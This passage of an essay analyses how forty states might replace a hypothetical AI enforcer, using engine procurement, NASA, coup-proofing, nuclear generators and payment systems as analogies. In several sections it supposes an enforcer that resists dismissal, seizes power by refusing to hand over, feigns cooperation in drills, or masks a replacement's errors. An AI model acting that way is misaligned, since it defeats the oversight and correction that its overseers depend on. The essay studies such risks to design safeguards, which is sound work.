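Suppose two enforcers each guard 20 of the forty states. After ten years, both have commanded robots, settled border scares and made well-known mistakes. If the states dismissed one, the other could take over its half. The remaining enforcer would have to learn 20 unfamiliar states, but the states would be judging it on ten years of real work instead of a series of tests. That record could bring them much closer to the 97.7 percent confidence they needed before replacing an incumbent worth 60.

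The surviving enforcer would need spare robots and computing power to take on twice the work, so the states would have to pay for capacity that usually sat idle. Some duties also don't divide by region, because a dangerous AI built in one half of the world would threaten the other half too.

Neyman also suggests dividing the work by function. One system could guard against biological threats, another could prevent the release of unsafe AI, and a third could negotiate between countries. Or one could decide what to do, a second could check that the decision was within the mandate, and a third could carry it out.

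Giving decision, verification and action to separate systems protects well against abuse, because no system could attack anyone by itself. But it doesn't give the states a replacement for any of the three. If the robots move only when all three systems do their part, the states now have three systems they can't do without instead of one.

Sharing the work among several systems would weaken the states in negotiations if every system were needed. In the earlier example, one operator split a gain of 1,100 equally with the states, which left them at −450. If three operators all had to agree to renewal, and the four parties split the same gain equally, the states would get 275 and end up at −725. The arrangement would also fail more often. If each system worked 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three would work at once only about 86 percent of the time.

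A system with a smaller job may be easier to replace, though. One that only verifies decisions needs no robots, so a rival could be cheaper to build and safer to keep. If separate systems handled separate threats, the states could dismiss the one that watched for bioterrorism while another still guarded their borders. Dividing the work by function does the most harm when each system is useless without the others.

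Full duplication would give both enforcers the whole job everywhere, so each could fully replace the other. But it is also the most expensive arrangement, and it would put two armed, superhuman systems in the same places.

### The Great Engine War

The US Air Force once split its fighter engine orders between two rival companies and changed their shares every year. Before that, in the 1970s, Pratt & Whitney was the only supplier of the F100, the engine in the F-15 and F-16. The F100 wore out quickly and sometimes stalled so badly that the pilot had to shut it down and restart it in flight. According to *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was* (2025), the company argued that the engine met its specifications and offered to fix the problems if the Air Force paid for all the work. Earlier, when the Navy pulled out of their joint purchase, the Air Force had to renegotiate the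 contract with its only supplier, and the cost rose by $522 million.

The Air Force began to fund a competing engine from General Electric. At first it only wanted to pressure Pratt & Whitney to be more cooperative, and nobody expected the new engine to win orders. But in February 1984 the Air Force ordered 120 engines from General Electric and 40 from Pratt & Whitney. Pratt & Whitney almost got no orders, because its price jumped for anything less than the full order. *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was* explains that the Air Force paid the higher price to preserve competition.

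GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* found that splitting the order that year cost more than giving all of it to either company would have. GAO still accepted the decision. The Air Force expected savings in later rounds, more responsive suppliers and protection if one factory stopped work.

Pratt & Whitney then won back orders. General Electric's share of yearly orders fell from 75 percent in fiscal year 1985 to 36 percent in 1990, and over those six years the two companies sold almost the same number of engines, 795 and 769.

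This is close to a real choice, repeated every year. A company that made a poor offer lost orders, and the Air Force never had to risk going without engines. The Air Force could also punish a supplier a little. The forty states can vote only to renew or dismiss their enforcer, but if they had two regional enforcers, they could move five countries from one to the other after the first had a bad year. They might be willing to do that over a few false alarms, which would never persuade them to end a mandate.

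### Did the competition save money?

According to Bolkcom's *Proposed Termination of Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) F136 Alternate Engine* (2006), the Air Force spent over $376 million developing the new engine and $600 million improving the old one to compete with it. In return, it got firm prices six years ahead for both engines and support, which no supplier had agreed to before.

Estimates of the savings vary. Bolkcom cites sources that put them at $4 billion over 20 years, or 21 percent. That figure comes from comparing the improved engines with the old F100, so it probably includes some savings that better engines would have brought without competition. In *Defense Acquisitions*, Sullivan (2007) also estimates about 21 percent, using Air Force data from the first four years, but measures it against the programme's own earlier forecast. In *Institute for Defense Analyses Cost Estimate for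 the Joint Strike Fighter Engine*, Woolsey (2007) examines this competition and a smaller Navy one. He estimates savings of 11 to 18 percent of the purchase price, before subtracting the cost of keeping two suppliers. Pratt & Whitney said there was no evidence of any savings.

The better argument for the competition is that the engines improved. *Thinking About an “Engine War”* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009) says the Air Force mainly wanted more reliable engines and got them. The forty states would also care more about reliability than price.

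However, both companies were modifying engines they already had. *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* (Camm and Glennan, 1993) lists the resulting low technical risk among the reasons for the programme's success. General Electric could draw on an engine of similar power that it was developing for a bomber. A company entering the market for AI enforcers would have no such head start if the states had banned every comparable system. In that case, the states would do better to appoint two enforcers at the beginning than to look for a second in year eight.

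### When is a second supplier worth paying for?

Economists disagree, even in theory, about whether sharing work among suppliers helps. Anton and Yao (1987), in *Second sourcing and the experience curve*, model the purchase of a weapon whose developer makes the first batch and lowers its costs with practice. A second company then bids against the developer for the rest. Suppose the developer can now do the job for 80 and the newcomer for 100. The developer can win by bidding just under 100, so it still makes a profit of nearly 20 from its experience. Without the newcomer, it could charge as much as the buyer would pay. A second source can therefore limit the price an experienced incumbent charges, even if the second source never wins the contract.

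In Anton and Yao's model, the developer also knows its own costs better than the government does. The contracts that cost the government least give the developer a reason to reveal those costs. If they are high, the government stops buying the new weapon and uses an existing alternative, even though the alternative costs more. The threat works because the government would carry it out. For the forty states, the equivalent is a second enforcer that is somewhat worse than the incumbent but that they would actually use.

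Riordan and Sappington (1989) are more pessimistic in *Second Sourcing*. In their model of defence procurement, a second source often helps little, and in many cases the expected result is worse than with a single supplier. One general reason for caution is that a developer who expects to share production has less to gain from designing a good system, so the states might get two adequate enforcers instead of one excellent one.

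Suppliers who share a contract may also stop competing. *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* reports that recent theory suggests splitting a contract between two bidders gives them strong incentives to collude, unless they are unsure of each other's costs. Two operators who each expected to keep 20 states whatever happened could both neglect their false alarms. But collusion isn't inevitable. *The effects of competition on defense contractor pricing behavior* (1988) examined five parts of the Sidewinder missile and found that the original supplier cut its prices by more after a second supplier arrived.

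The argument over the F-35 fighter shows how hard it is to settle such questions for a particular purchase. Congress wanted a second, competing engine for the plane, but the Pentagon repeatedly tried to cancel the project. Sullivan, reporting for GAO, put the extra cost of competition at $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion and calculated that savings of 10.3 to 12.3 percent would repay it. Woolsey put the extra cost at $8.8 billion. Repaying that would take savings of 40 percent on the purchase price, which he considered implausible, or 18 percent if the companies also competed for maintenance. The estimates differ partly because Woolsey counted the added expense of maintaining two kinds of engine, while Sullivan assumed there would be none. Congress stopped the funding in 2011, and General Electric and its partner Rolls-Royce gave up that December, according to the Congressional Research Service's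 *F-35 Alternate Engine Program*.

These calculations mostly compare prices, so they understate what a second enforcer could be worth. In the earlier bargaining example, having a proven replacement available improved the states' position by 542.5, even though they kept the incumbent. The states could pay a great deal for a second enforcer and still come out ahead, as long as it was safe and worked.

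### NASA's second spacecraft

In 2014 NASA hired two companies, Boeing and SpaceX, to fly astronauts to the International Space Station in spacecraft of different designs. NASA calls this "dissimilar redundancy". If a fault grounds one design, the other should still be able to fly.

SpaceX's Dragon capsule began carrying crews in 2020. Boeing's Starliner carried its first two astronauts in June 2024, and several of its thrusters shut down as it approached the International Space Station. NASA sent the capsule home empty. The astronauts had expected to stay eight days but spent nine months in space and came back in a Dragon in March 2025, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Next Boeing Starliner mission will carry no astronauts* (2025).

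Having two suppliers worked, in that the second one brought the crew home. But NASA then depended on SpaceX for crew flights, apart from seats on Russia's Soyuz. On 5 June 2025, President Trump suggested cancelling the government contracts of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX. Musk replied that the company would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately, but withdrew the threat within hours. The quarrel was not about price or the quality of the service, and NASA could have done little about it.

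NASA and Boeing later cut their contract from six missions to four. According to CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck at space* (2026), the next flight was to carry no crew and launch no earlier than April 2026, but was still only a plan in late September. Wall (2026) adds in *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028* that NASA doesn't know when it will certify the capsule for crews.

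Then SpaceX's Dragon, the reliable option, began to look temporary. Ζώης (2026) reports in *Η NASA ξαναβάζει στο παιχνίδι το Starliner της Boeing* that SpaceX plans to retire Dragon by 2030, and that NASA decided to order two more Starliner missions and pay for some of the repairs. Rochefort (2026) says in *Crew Dragon bientôt à la retraite* only that SpaceX was seriously considering the retirement. Either way, twelve years after hiring Boeing, NASA is spending more on a spacecraft that has not yet brought a crew home.

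That may well be sensible, because without Boeing, NASA could end up with no American spacecraft. But two suppliers easily became one, and the same could happen with the forty states' enforcers. The surviving enforcer would then be indispensable until the states had built another, as with a standby that has taken over. Starting with three would give them more time to build a replacement.

### What if two enforcers disagree?

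Neyman leaves open how the American and Chinese night watchmen would settle a dispute. His example is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which the American system would try to stop while the Chinese system would try to keep the American one from intervening. A disagreement about the rules is a legal question when there is only one enforcer, but between two it could start the kind of war they were built to prevent.

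In *Coup-Proofing* (1999), the defence analyst James Quinlivan described how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria built parallel forces to protect their rulers from the regular army. A parallel force must be loyal and strong enough to fight disloyal units near the capital and in other key places, but it doesn't have to be able to defeat the whole army.

In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), the political scientist Erica De Bruin tested how well this works, using data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who balanced the army with presidential guards, militarised police or militias. But soldiers' resentment of the new forces could provoke coup attempts, and those attempts were more likely to grow into civil wars. Rulers who already fear a coup have the most reason to create a rival force, so some of the extra attempts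 might have happened anyway.

Sudan experienced both dangers. Omar al-Bashir's government created the Rapid Support Forces in 2013, largely from militias that had fought in Darfur, and Bashir came to rely on them as a counterweight to the army. In 2019 the two forces removed him together. Four years later, the army and the Rapid Support Forces went to war after a dispute over how quickly they should merge, and more than ten million people fled their homes.

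Engineers could build AI enforcers without the resentment of a rival or the wish to rule that motivated Sudan's generals. But the governments and companies behind two enforcers might have both motives, especially if each side controlled one. Dividing the world between an American and a Chinese system would recreate the rivalry that a shared enforcer was supposed to end.

A second enforcer could still provide the protection that Quinlivan describes without matching the first one everywhere. It might guard only the first system's power supply and main data centres, so that it could switch that system off if it kept operating after its mandate expired. But the second enforcer would be a poor replacement because it would have no experience of the rest of the job.

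The states would also need a rule for when the two systems disagree. They could let either system act alone, or require both to agree. Requiring agreement makes an unjustified attack less likely, but it helps an invader who can confuse one of the systems. If the states were willing to build a third system, the three could vote.

### Would they make the same mistakes?

Suppose each of two enforcers misses 10 percent of invasions. If either may act alone, an invasion succeeds only when both miss it. The chance of that is

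P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the chance that each system fails, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. A correlation of 0 means that one system's failure says nothing about the other's, and 1 means that they always fail together. With independent systems, both fail in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of cases. With a correlation of 0.5, both fail in 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5 percent, so the states lose half of the benefit.

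If each system also mistakes 10 percent of harmless exercises for invasions, the choice of rule matters too:

| Rule | Missed invasions: independent | Missed invasions: correlation 0.5 | False alarms: independent | False alarms: correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Either may act alone | 1% | 5.5% | 19% | 14.5% |
| Both must agree | 19% | 14.5% | 1% | 5.5% |

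Two systems can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Three independent systems deciding by majority vote would reduce both to 2.8 percent.

Correlated errors do the most harm when the states want to replace a system that has failed. If the two systems' errors are independent, the second has a 90 percent chance of getting right a case that the first got wrong. With a correlation of 0.5, that chance falls to 45 percent. The states might test the second enforcer on ordinary cases, find it 90 percent reliable, and dismiss the first for mistakes that the second would usually repeat.

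In the 1980s, programmers discovered how hard independence is to achieve. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program without working together. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran every version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently. On two of those cases, eight versions failed.

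Some programmers made the same logical errors, and some cases were hard for everybody. A second version was still useful, since two versions failed together much less often than one failed alone. The experiment used students and a single problem, so it is no basis for estimating how often two professional systems would fail together. But it does show that keeping the developers apart is not enough to make their mistakes independent.

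Language models may be worse in this respect, because their developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Picking at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

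Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that adjusts for how often accurate models would agree by chance. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. This is a problem for Neyman's division into systems that decide and systems that verify, because a verifier might approve a mistake it would have made itself.

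Later work suggests that the similarity goes beyond test questions. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers were variations on "time is a river" or "time is a weaver." These metaphors aren't mistakes, so the result is evidence of similar habits rather than similar errors.

Some of the shared errors may also come from mistakes in the tests. When the best models answer almost everything correctly, a larger share of their remaining errors may be on questions where the answer key is wrong, and good models will be marked wrong for the same answer. Nobody has measured how correlated models' errors are on any task like detecting an invasion. Still, the states couldn't assume that their two enforcers would err independently just because different companies had built them.

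Engine buyers have faced the same problem. In the smaller Navy competition, Pratt & Whitney built engines to General Electric's design, so a design flaw would have affected both suppliers' engines. Sullivan also warned that the F-35's main engine was derived from the F-22 fighter's engine and could share its faults. Almost the whole American fighter fleet might then depend on similar engine cores from one company.

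The states could reduce the overlap by using different base models, as they would for a successor, and different training data and methods. They should also give the two enforcers separate sensors. Two unrelated systems that read the same satellite images would both miss an army that had learned to hide from that satellite.

To find out how much overlap remained, auditors could run both systems on the same difficult cases and count how often they failed together. This would work reasonably well for common mistakes such as false alarms, but rare disasters would be harder to measure. If the systems failed together once in 10,000 cases, the auditors would need about 30,000 realistic tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

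## Can a handover be rehearsed?

Tests on recorded cases can show whether a second system would have made good decisions, but not whether it could take command of the robots or whether the incumbent would give them up. To learn that, the forty states would need to rehearse a handover, with the incumbent transferring real duties to a replacement while the states can still reverse the transfer.

A rehearsal has to show that the replacement can do the work, that the incumbent will give up control, and that the world stays safe during the transfer. Success at one is little evidence of the others. The replacement might perform well only because the incumbent never fully gave up control, or the incumbent might step aside for a replacement that then misses an invasion. The ten-year example assumes that the enforcer stops when its term ends, and rehearsals would let the states check that assumption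 before they have to rely on it.

### From watching to commanding

The states could begin in year six with parallel running, in which the replacement receives the same sensor data as the incumbent and records what it would do, without issuing any commands. This could cover thousands of cases at little risk. Auditors should judge the replacement's decisions by what happened later, not by whether the incumbent agreed. But if the replacement would have sent a warning that the incumbent didn't send, nobody can tell whether the warning would have worked. Parallel running also doesn't test whether the incumbent will yield, because the incumbent keeps full control at this stage.

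They could then transfer one function, such as inspecting registered data centres, for three months. The incumbent could redo a bad inspection the following week, so a mistake would do less harm than a mistake about an invasion. The incumbent would have to hand over some of its keys, and auditors could watch for attempts to keep using them.

Next, eight neighbouring states could let the replacement do the whole job in their region. It would have to combine duties, for example by moving robots to a border without neglecting its inspections. A tense region would be a better test than a quiet one, but its governments would be less willing to volunteer. Even a replacement that had managed every region in turn might fail when it had to guard all of them at once.

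The states would therefore also need to rehearse a full transfer of control and its return. For a week, the replacement would command everything while the incumbent kept running, without access to the equipment but ready to resume. The replacement would then have to give up control too, and it could seize power by refusing.

Finally, the states could repeat the full transfer at unannounced times. A small committee would draw the dates by lot and keep them secret from both operators and all forty governments. Nobody could spend the previous month preparing, and an aggressor couldn't plan an attack for the week of the drill.

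Somebody must be able to call off the rehearsal at any stage if it goes wrong. The treaty organisation should have this power, not the incumbent, because the incumbent could end every drill by declaring an emergency.

This sequence conflicts with the cautious plan of keeping a standby in encrypted storage until year nine, because it would repeatedly put a second superhuman system in command of real robots several years earlier. States that fear the replacement more than they fear a bad incumbent should stop at parallel running.

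Some systems can't change hands gradually. The European Central Bank planned to replace its payment system, TARGET2, in a single "Big Bang" because the old and new systems routed messages in incompatible ways. It scheduled a series of rehearsals, some involving every participant. The states could avoid this problem by requiring standard connections from the start, so that two enforcers could run side by side.

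### Planned outages and tested exits

Google has deliberately interrupted one of its own services to stop people from depending on it too much. The service, Chubby, helps many computers coordinate, for instance by letting only one program at a time change a shared file (Burrows, 2006). Its designers put reliability ahead of speed, and it proved so reliable that other teams at Google began building services that could not work without it and failed when it did.

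Google's engineers responded by setting a target for how often Chubby should be available and making sure the service did not exceed it by much. If no real failure had used up the permitted downtime in a quarter, they switched the service off for a while. Teams that had come to depend on it found out early, while the dependence was still easy to fix. Google's *Service Level Objectives* draws the general lesson that users rely on the performance they get, whatever the provider has promised.

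The forty states would have the same trouble with an expiry date. The treaty would guarantee them ten years of enforcement, but after a few renewals they would plan as if enforcement would never end. A rehearsal could reveal, for example, that a government had connected its border defences to the incumbent's warnings, and that the defences stopped working when the warnings came from anyone else.

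Chubby's outages test only the users, though, not a replacement. Google's teams also had no enemies waiting for the service to go down. An announced outage of the enforcer would invite an invasion, so the states would do better to test their dependence on the incumbent while a replacement is in operation.

European law already requires some companies to prepare for leaving a supplier. *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. When a technology supplier supports a critical function, the firm must be able to end the contract without disrupting its business or harming its customers. It must also identify alternatives and have exit plans that are "sufficiently tested and reviewed periodically". Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026), a commercial guide to the rules, adds that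 contracts must require the supplier to keep working during a transition period long enough for the firm to move.

The states could put similar duties into the mandate. But "sufficiently tested" is vague, and a bank could test its plan by having managers talk through it in a meeting. The law has applied only since January 2025, so it is better evidence that regulators take this kind of dependence seriously than that tested plans work.

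### How many successes are enough?

Earlier, the states needed about 97.7 percent confidence in a replacement before dismissing an incumbent worth 60. Suppose they want to establish this by counting successful rehearsals. If the replacement works with probability R each time, the chance that it succeeds n times in a row is R multiplied by itself n times. To be 95 percent confident that its reliability is at least R, the states need enough successes, with no failures, that

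Rⁿ ≤ 0.05

For R = 0.977, the states need at least 129 trials without a failure. If a replacement works less than 97.7 percent of the time, its chance of getting through all 129 without a failure is less than one in 20.

The same formula shows what shorter and longer runs of success would let the states do, if they cautiously treat the reliability they have established as the chance that the replacement will work:

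| Successes with no failure | Reliability established | The states could dismiss an incumbent worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | −458 |
| 29 | 90% | −24 |
| 59 | 95% | 31 |
| 129 | 97.7% | 60 |
| 299 | 99% | 74 |

Five good rehearsals would therefore help only against a disastrous incumbent. Fewer would be enough for any given incumbent if a lapse cost less.

This standard is severe. A replacement that worked 99 percent of the time would justify the switch, but it would have only a 27 percent chance of completing 129 trials without a failure. The states could allow one failure if they ran 205 trials instead. They would have to choose the number of trials in advance, because if they added trials after each failure until the replacement passed, a bad one would pass too often.

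A less cautious delegate could accept fewer trials. Suppose she starts by treating every level of reliability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After n successes and no failures, her estimate of the chance that the replacement works next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which passes the required level after 42 trials. The 87 further trials that a more cautious delegate would require reduce the risk that the successes were luck.

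Under a programme described by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the industry's regulator, backup generators at American nuclear power stations were normally tested at least once a month, and more often after two failures in 20 attempts. At one a month, even 42 full transfers would take three and a half years, and 130 would take almost 11, longer than the enforcer's mandate. If each transfer lasted a week and they were held one after another, 130 would take two and a half years.

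The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, so that each provides new information. Suppose the 130 rehearsals consist of 13 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the replacement responds the same way every time a scenario is repeated. The states have then in effect run 13 trials, which establish a reliability of only 79 percent.

The drills must also be representative of the real job. Suppose they leave out 5 percent of real situations, and the replacement handles every situation except those. It will pass 130 trials, or 13,000, and still work only 95 percent of the time.

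### Do tests predict real failures?

The nuclear industry's backup generators provide unusually good evidence on this. If a power station loses its outside electricity supply, diesel generators must start within seconds and keep the safety equipment running. More than 95 percent of their starts are tests, according to Ma (2023), in *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, so analysts have worried that the published failure rates may not apply to emergencies. Ma compared those rates with what happened in genuine emergencies at 95 plants between 2003 and 2022:

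| Task | Real emergencies | Failures expected | Failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 597 starts | 1.3 | 0 |
| Take the load and run for the first hour | 347 attempts | 1.1 | 1 |
| Keep running after the first hour | 5,346 hours | 6.3 | 4 |

The generators did about as well as predicted, or slightly better. The evidence is weaker than it looks because failures are so rare. Even if the true failure rate in emergencies were twice the published one, there would be about a 7 percent chance of seeing no failed starts. But a failure rate ten times higher in emergencies than in tests would clearly have shown up.

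These are also averages over more than 200 generators. Three generators from one manufacturer failed 25 times, compared with about nine failures expected from the average, and four from another failed 38 times, compared with 12 expected. The states would have one replacement and no similar machines to compare it with, so they would have to learn its reliability from its own record.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's earlier *Emergency Diesel Generator Executive Summary* found a large gap in what the tests covered. It examined failures from 1987 to 1993 and attributed about 70 percent of the generators' unreliability to maintenance that was under way when the emergency came. Of 19 plants with a reliability target of 97.5 percent, 18 met it if the analysts ignored maintenance, and none did if they included it. Many leaks and loose parts also appeared only after a generator had been running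 for more than an hour, so the short monthly tests could miss them.

The tests therefore predicted fairly well whether a ready generator would start, but gave little information about whether it would be ready. This is a strong argument for unannounced rehearsals, because the incumbent could fail during a week when engineers are updating the replacement, and nobody schedules a drill for such a week.

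Outside nuclear power, the evidence is less encouraging. *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators* analyses two large sets of operating records for the kind of generator that hospitals and airports use, and finds that the usual reliability measures do not adequately predict how the generators will perform in a power cut.

The payment system TARGET2 shows that a backup can work poorly even when a great deal depends on it. The system ran from two regions with two sites in each. If one site failed, operators could move the service to the other site in that region or to the other region. TARGET2 began operating in November 2007, but its operators did not use either procedure in a real emergency until 2020. In August of that year, the move to the neighbouring site took about an hour, but faults there kept some users from their control screens until almost ten that night. In October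 the neighbouring site couldn't take over at all. Because of a miscommunication, staff also wrongly thought that a separate emergency system was unavailable. They moved the service to the other region, and payments fully resumed 10 hours and 40 minutes after they had stopped.

An independent review for the ECB listed backup testing among the weaknesses. According to BTW Media's summary, many tests covered one component at a time, while the October fault affected both sites in the region at once. Testing each part of an enforcer's handover separately would likewise miss faults that affect several parts at once. It would also miss mistakes that people make mainly when they are tired, hurried and dealing with several failures together, such as the false report about the emergency system.

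### What a drill leaves out

Generators and payment systems mostly fail by accident, but an enforcer has opponents who can choose when to act. Suppose a government wants to invade its neighbour and learns that the replacement has taken over for a week. If it attacks now, the incumbent can be back in command within minutes, but if it waits until the states have dismissed the incumbent for good, it will face only the replacement. A sensible invader would wait, so 130 peaceful drills might mean only that the incumbent could still return. Keeping the dates secret prevents an attack timed for the drill, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to attack during one.

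The states could have a team of experts play the aggressor, with simulated troop movements and hidden computers. That would test the replacement against clever opponents, but not against whatever a hostile government had spent ten years preparing in secret.

The incumbent could also make a drill misleading by quietly correcting the replacement's mistakes, perhaps with good intentions, so that the replacement looked more capable than it was. Disconnecting the incumbent from the equipment would prevent this only if auditors also controlled every channel between the two systems. After a real dismissal, an incumbent that wanted to stay could withhold this help.

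Giving up power for a week also doesn't show that the incumbent would give it up permanently. A system that wanted to stay in office would have good reason to cooperate with drills, since refusing would reveal its intentions and it would lose nothing by taking part. The states would learn more if the incumbent could not tell a drill from a real dismissal. But that would be hard to arrange, because a system with sensors in forty countries would probably know right away whether the delegates had voted to dismiss it.

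Some parts of a handover are too dangerous to rehearse. Nobody would release a dangerous AI to find out whether the replacement could stop it, or send the incumbent out of reach to see what aggressors would do. If the states did make their drills that realistic, a failed drill would mean a full lapse. Replacing an incumbent worth 60 with a proven successor gains 25, while a lapse would lose 1,060. Across 130 drills, the risk of a lapse in each would have to be below about one in 5,500 for the gain to outweigh the expected loss. The states would therefore need very good evidence that the replacement was safe before they could start the drills meant to provide that evidence.

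If the incumbent were ready to return within a day, a failed drill would do far less harm, about 5 at the earlier rate of 5 for each day without enforcement. But an invader would wait if the incumbent could return that quickly, which makes the drill less realistic. The states can reduce this conflict between safety and realism by making most rehearsals safe and a few more realistic, but they can't remove it.

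### Taking turns

If drills differ too much from a real handover, the states could make handovers part of ordinary operation. Two enforcers would alternate every six months. The one off duty would have no access to the equipment, and calling it back early would take days instead of minutes. The transition an aggressor might wait for would then be a routine event that happened twice a year. The delegates would also have years of work by both systems to compare when they voted.

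However, rotation would supply fewer handovers than the formula requires. Twenty successful handovers in ten years would establish a reliability of 86 percent if the states counted both systems together. Monthly rotation would provide about 120, but each system would take over only 60 times, which would establish about 95 percent for each. Each turn would also include a month of actual enforcement, though, which is much better evidence than a successful handover alone.

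TARGET2 is again a reason for some caution. According to BTW Media, its operators tied their backup tests to planned rotations between sites, and held none between the rotations of 2019 and 2020. A planned rotation starts from a working system, with staff who know what is coming. In October 2020 the operators had to switch away from a system that had broken down, which was much harder. Similarly, a backup enforcer that has swapped smoothly with the current one 20 times could still be unready to take over if the current one fails without warning or refuses to cooperate.

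Rotation would also burden the states every year, even if they never dismissed an enforcer. They would need two complete enforcers, with all the dangers of a second armed system. If each change lost them 1 on the scale used earlier, a tenth of the original switching cost, 20 changes would lose them 20, most of the 25 they hoped to gain by replacing a mediocre incumbent. And if one system were worth 100 and the other 60, taking turns would give the states an average of 80, because they would spend half the decade with the worse one to keep it ready.

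Rotation makes most sense when the two systems are nearly equal and practice makes each change easy. If they aren't nearly equal, the states could hold one long transfer near the end of the term and schedule the renewal vote in the middle of it. The replacement would already be in command when the delegates met, so a vote against renewal would require no handover. The incumbent would be running without its equipment, so it would have no robots with which to resist the vote.

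The timing of the vote would favour the replacement, though. Under the two-thirds rule, any 14 states could block the incumbent's return and so install the replacement for years against the wishes of the other 26. To prevent that, the states could make the replacement's appointment temporary and require a separate vote to give it a full mandate.

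## Can a lapse be made survivable?

The forty states would need 129 flawless rehearsals before dismissing a mediocre incumbent because a lapse would do them so much harm. If L is the value of a lapse, they should replace an incumbent worth 60 with a system that works with probability p if

85p + L(1 − p) > 60

which means that

p > (60 − L) ÷ (85 − L)

The less harm a lapse would do, the less certain they have to be:

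| Value of a lapse | Chance of working that the replacement needs | Rehearsals needed, with no failure |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 97.7% | 129 |
| −500 | 95.7% | 69 |
| −100 | 86.5% | 21 |
| 0 | 70.6% | 9 |

Halving the harm from a lapse still leaves 69 rehearsals, so modest precautions don't help much. But if the states could cut the harm to 100, they would need only 21 rehearsals, which would take under two years at one a month. The rehearsals could also be more realistic, because the states could accept more risk in each one. A lapse would lose 160 compared with keeping the incumbent, and a successful switch would still gain 25, so the states could accept a risk of a lapse of about one in 134 per rehearsal, instead of one in 5,500.

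The states can reduce the harm by making a lapse shorter or by making each day of it less dangerous.

### Voting before it is urgent

In the ten-year example, the states vote at the start of year ten. Suppose a successor takes three years to build and test. If they refuse renewal and have nothing ready, they will spend two years without an enforcer. If they vote at the start of year seven instead, the successor can be ready with a year to spare.

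An early refusal starts a search, and the states can see how the search is going before the incumbent leaves. Suppose it has an even chance of producing a proven successor in time, and that otherwise the states can keep the incumbent, still worth 60. Refusing is then worth

0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 60 = 72.5

That is 12.5 more than renewing immediately, so the states should refuse if the search costs less. An even chance of success is enough because a failed search leaves them with a mediocre enforcer instead of a lapse. They would still need the rehearsals to discover that the search has failed while the incumbent is still in office. The operator could also charge more after a failed search, so the states should settle the terms of any extension before they vote.

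Early votes have other drawbacks. The delegates would have six years of evidence instead of nine, and they might renew an incumbent that then began to deteriorate in year eight. An operator that lost the vote would have four years left on a contract it knew was ending, and little reason to keep its best engineers on it. If the incumbent wanted to stay, it would also have longer to make itself hard to replace.

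### The caretaker that stays

If the successor is late, the states could give the incumbent a caretaker extension, a short term with reduced powers. For six months it might keep stopping invasions and dangerous AI projects, but it would not be allowed to install new sensors, improve itself or help draft the next mandate. These limits would give it fewer ways to entrench itself during the extension.

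When the six months end, the states face the same decision. If the successor still isn't ready, a lapse is as dangerous as before, so they will grant another six months. Twenty of these extensions add up to a second ten-year term, even though the states refused to renew the mandate. Britain's emergency services kept using Airwave in much the same way.

A caretaker's powers can also grow. After an election in June 2010, Belgium's parties took 541 days to form a government. By convention, the outgoing cabinet was supposed to handle only current business, but in 2011 it sent fighter jets to Libya, with parliament's approval. Some decisions can't wait a year and a half. If someone developed a new weapon during the enforcer's fourth extension, the states would probably let it upgrade itself to meet the threat.

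The simplest limit is a maximum of two extensions. But if a lapse is still worth −1,000 when the second extension runs out, everyone will expect the states to change the rule. They could instead require a larger majority each time, such as 21 votes for the first extension, 27 for the second and 34 for the third. That would make a long series of extensions less likely, but any seven states could block the third extension and demand concessions from the others.

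It would be better for each extension to cover fewer duties than the last. During the first, the successor could take over data-centre inspections, and during the second, the defence of one region. Each transfer would reduce what the states stood to lose if the incumbent left, so refusing the next extension would be easier. The fee should also fall with each extension, so that the operator doesn't profit from delay. None of this would help if the successor didn't work.

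### A final extension in Lebanon

The UN Security Council recently combined an early decision, a final date and a period of reduced powers for the UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL), which has been in the south of the country since 1978. The council usually renewed the force's mandate every year, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The UN Security Council Decides on One Final Extension of UNIFIL's Mandate*. Israel and the United States wanted the force to leave because they thought it had failed to stop the militant group Hezbollah from building up its weapons.

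In August 2025 the UN Security Council unanimously extended UNIFIL's mandate "for a final time", until 31 December 2026. The resolution, printed in *Security Council Extends UNIFIL's Mandate* (2025), requires the force to stop its operations on that date and withdraw within a year. During the withdrawal it may protect UN staff, rescue aid workers in danger, and help to protect civilians as far as it can, but it loses its main job of monitoring the area. The council also asked the Secretary-General to suggest by 1 June 2026 what could follow.

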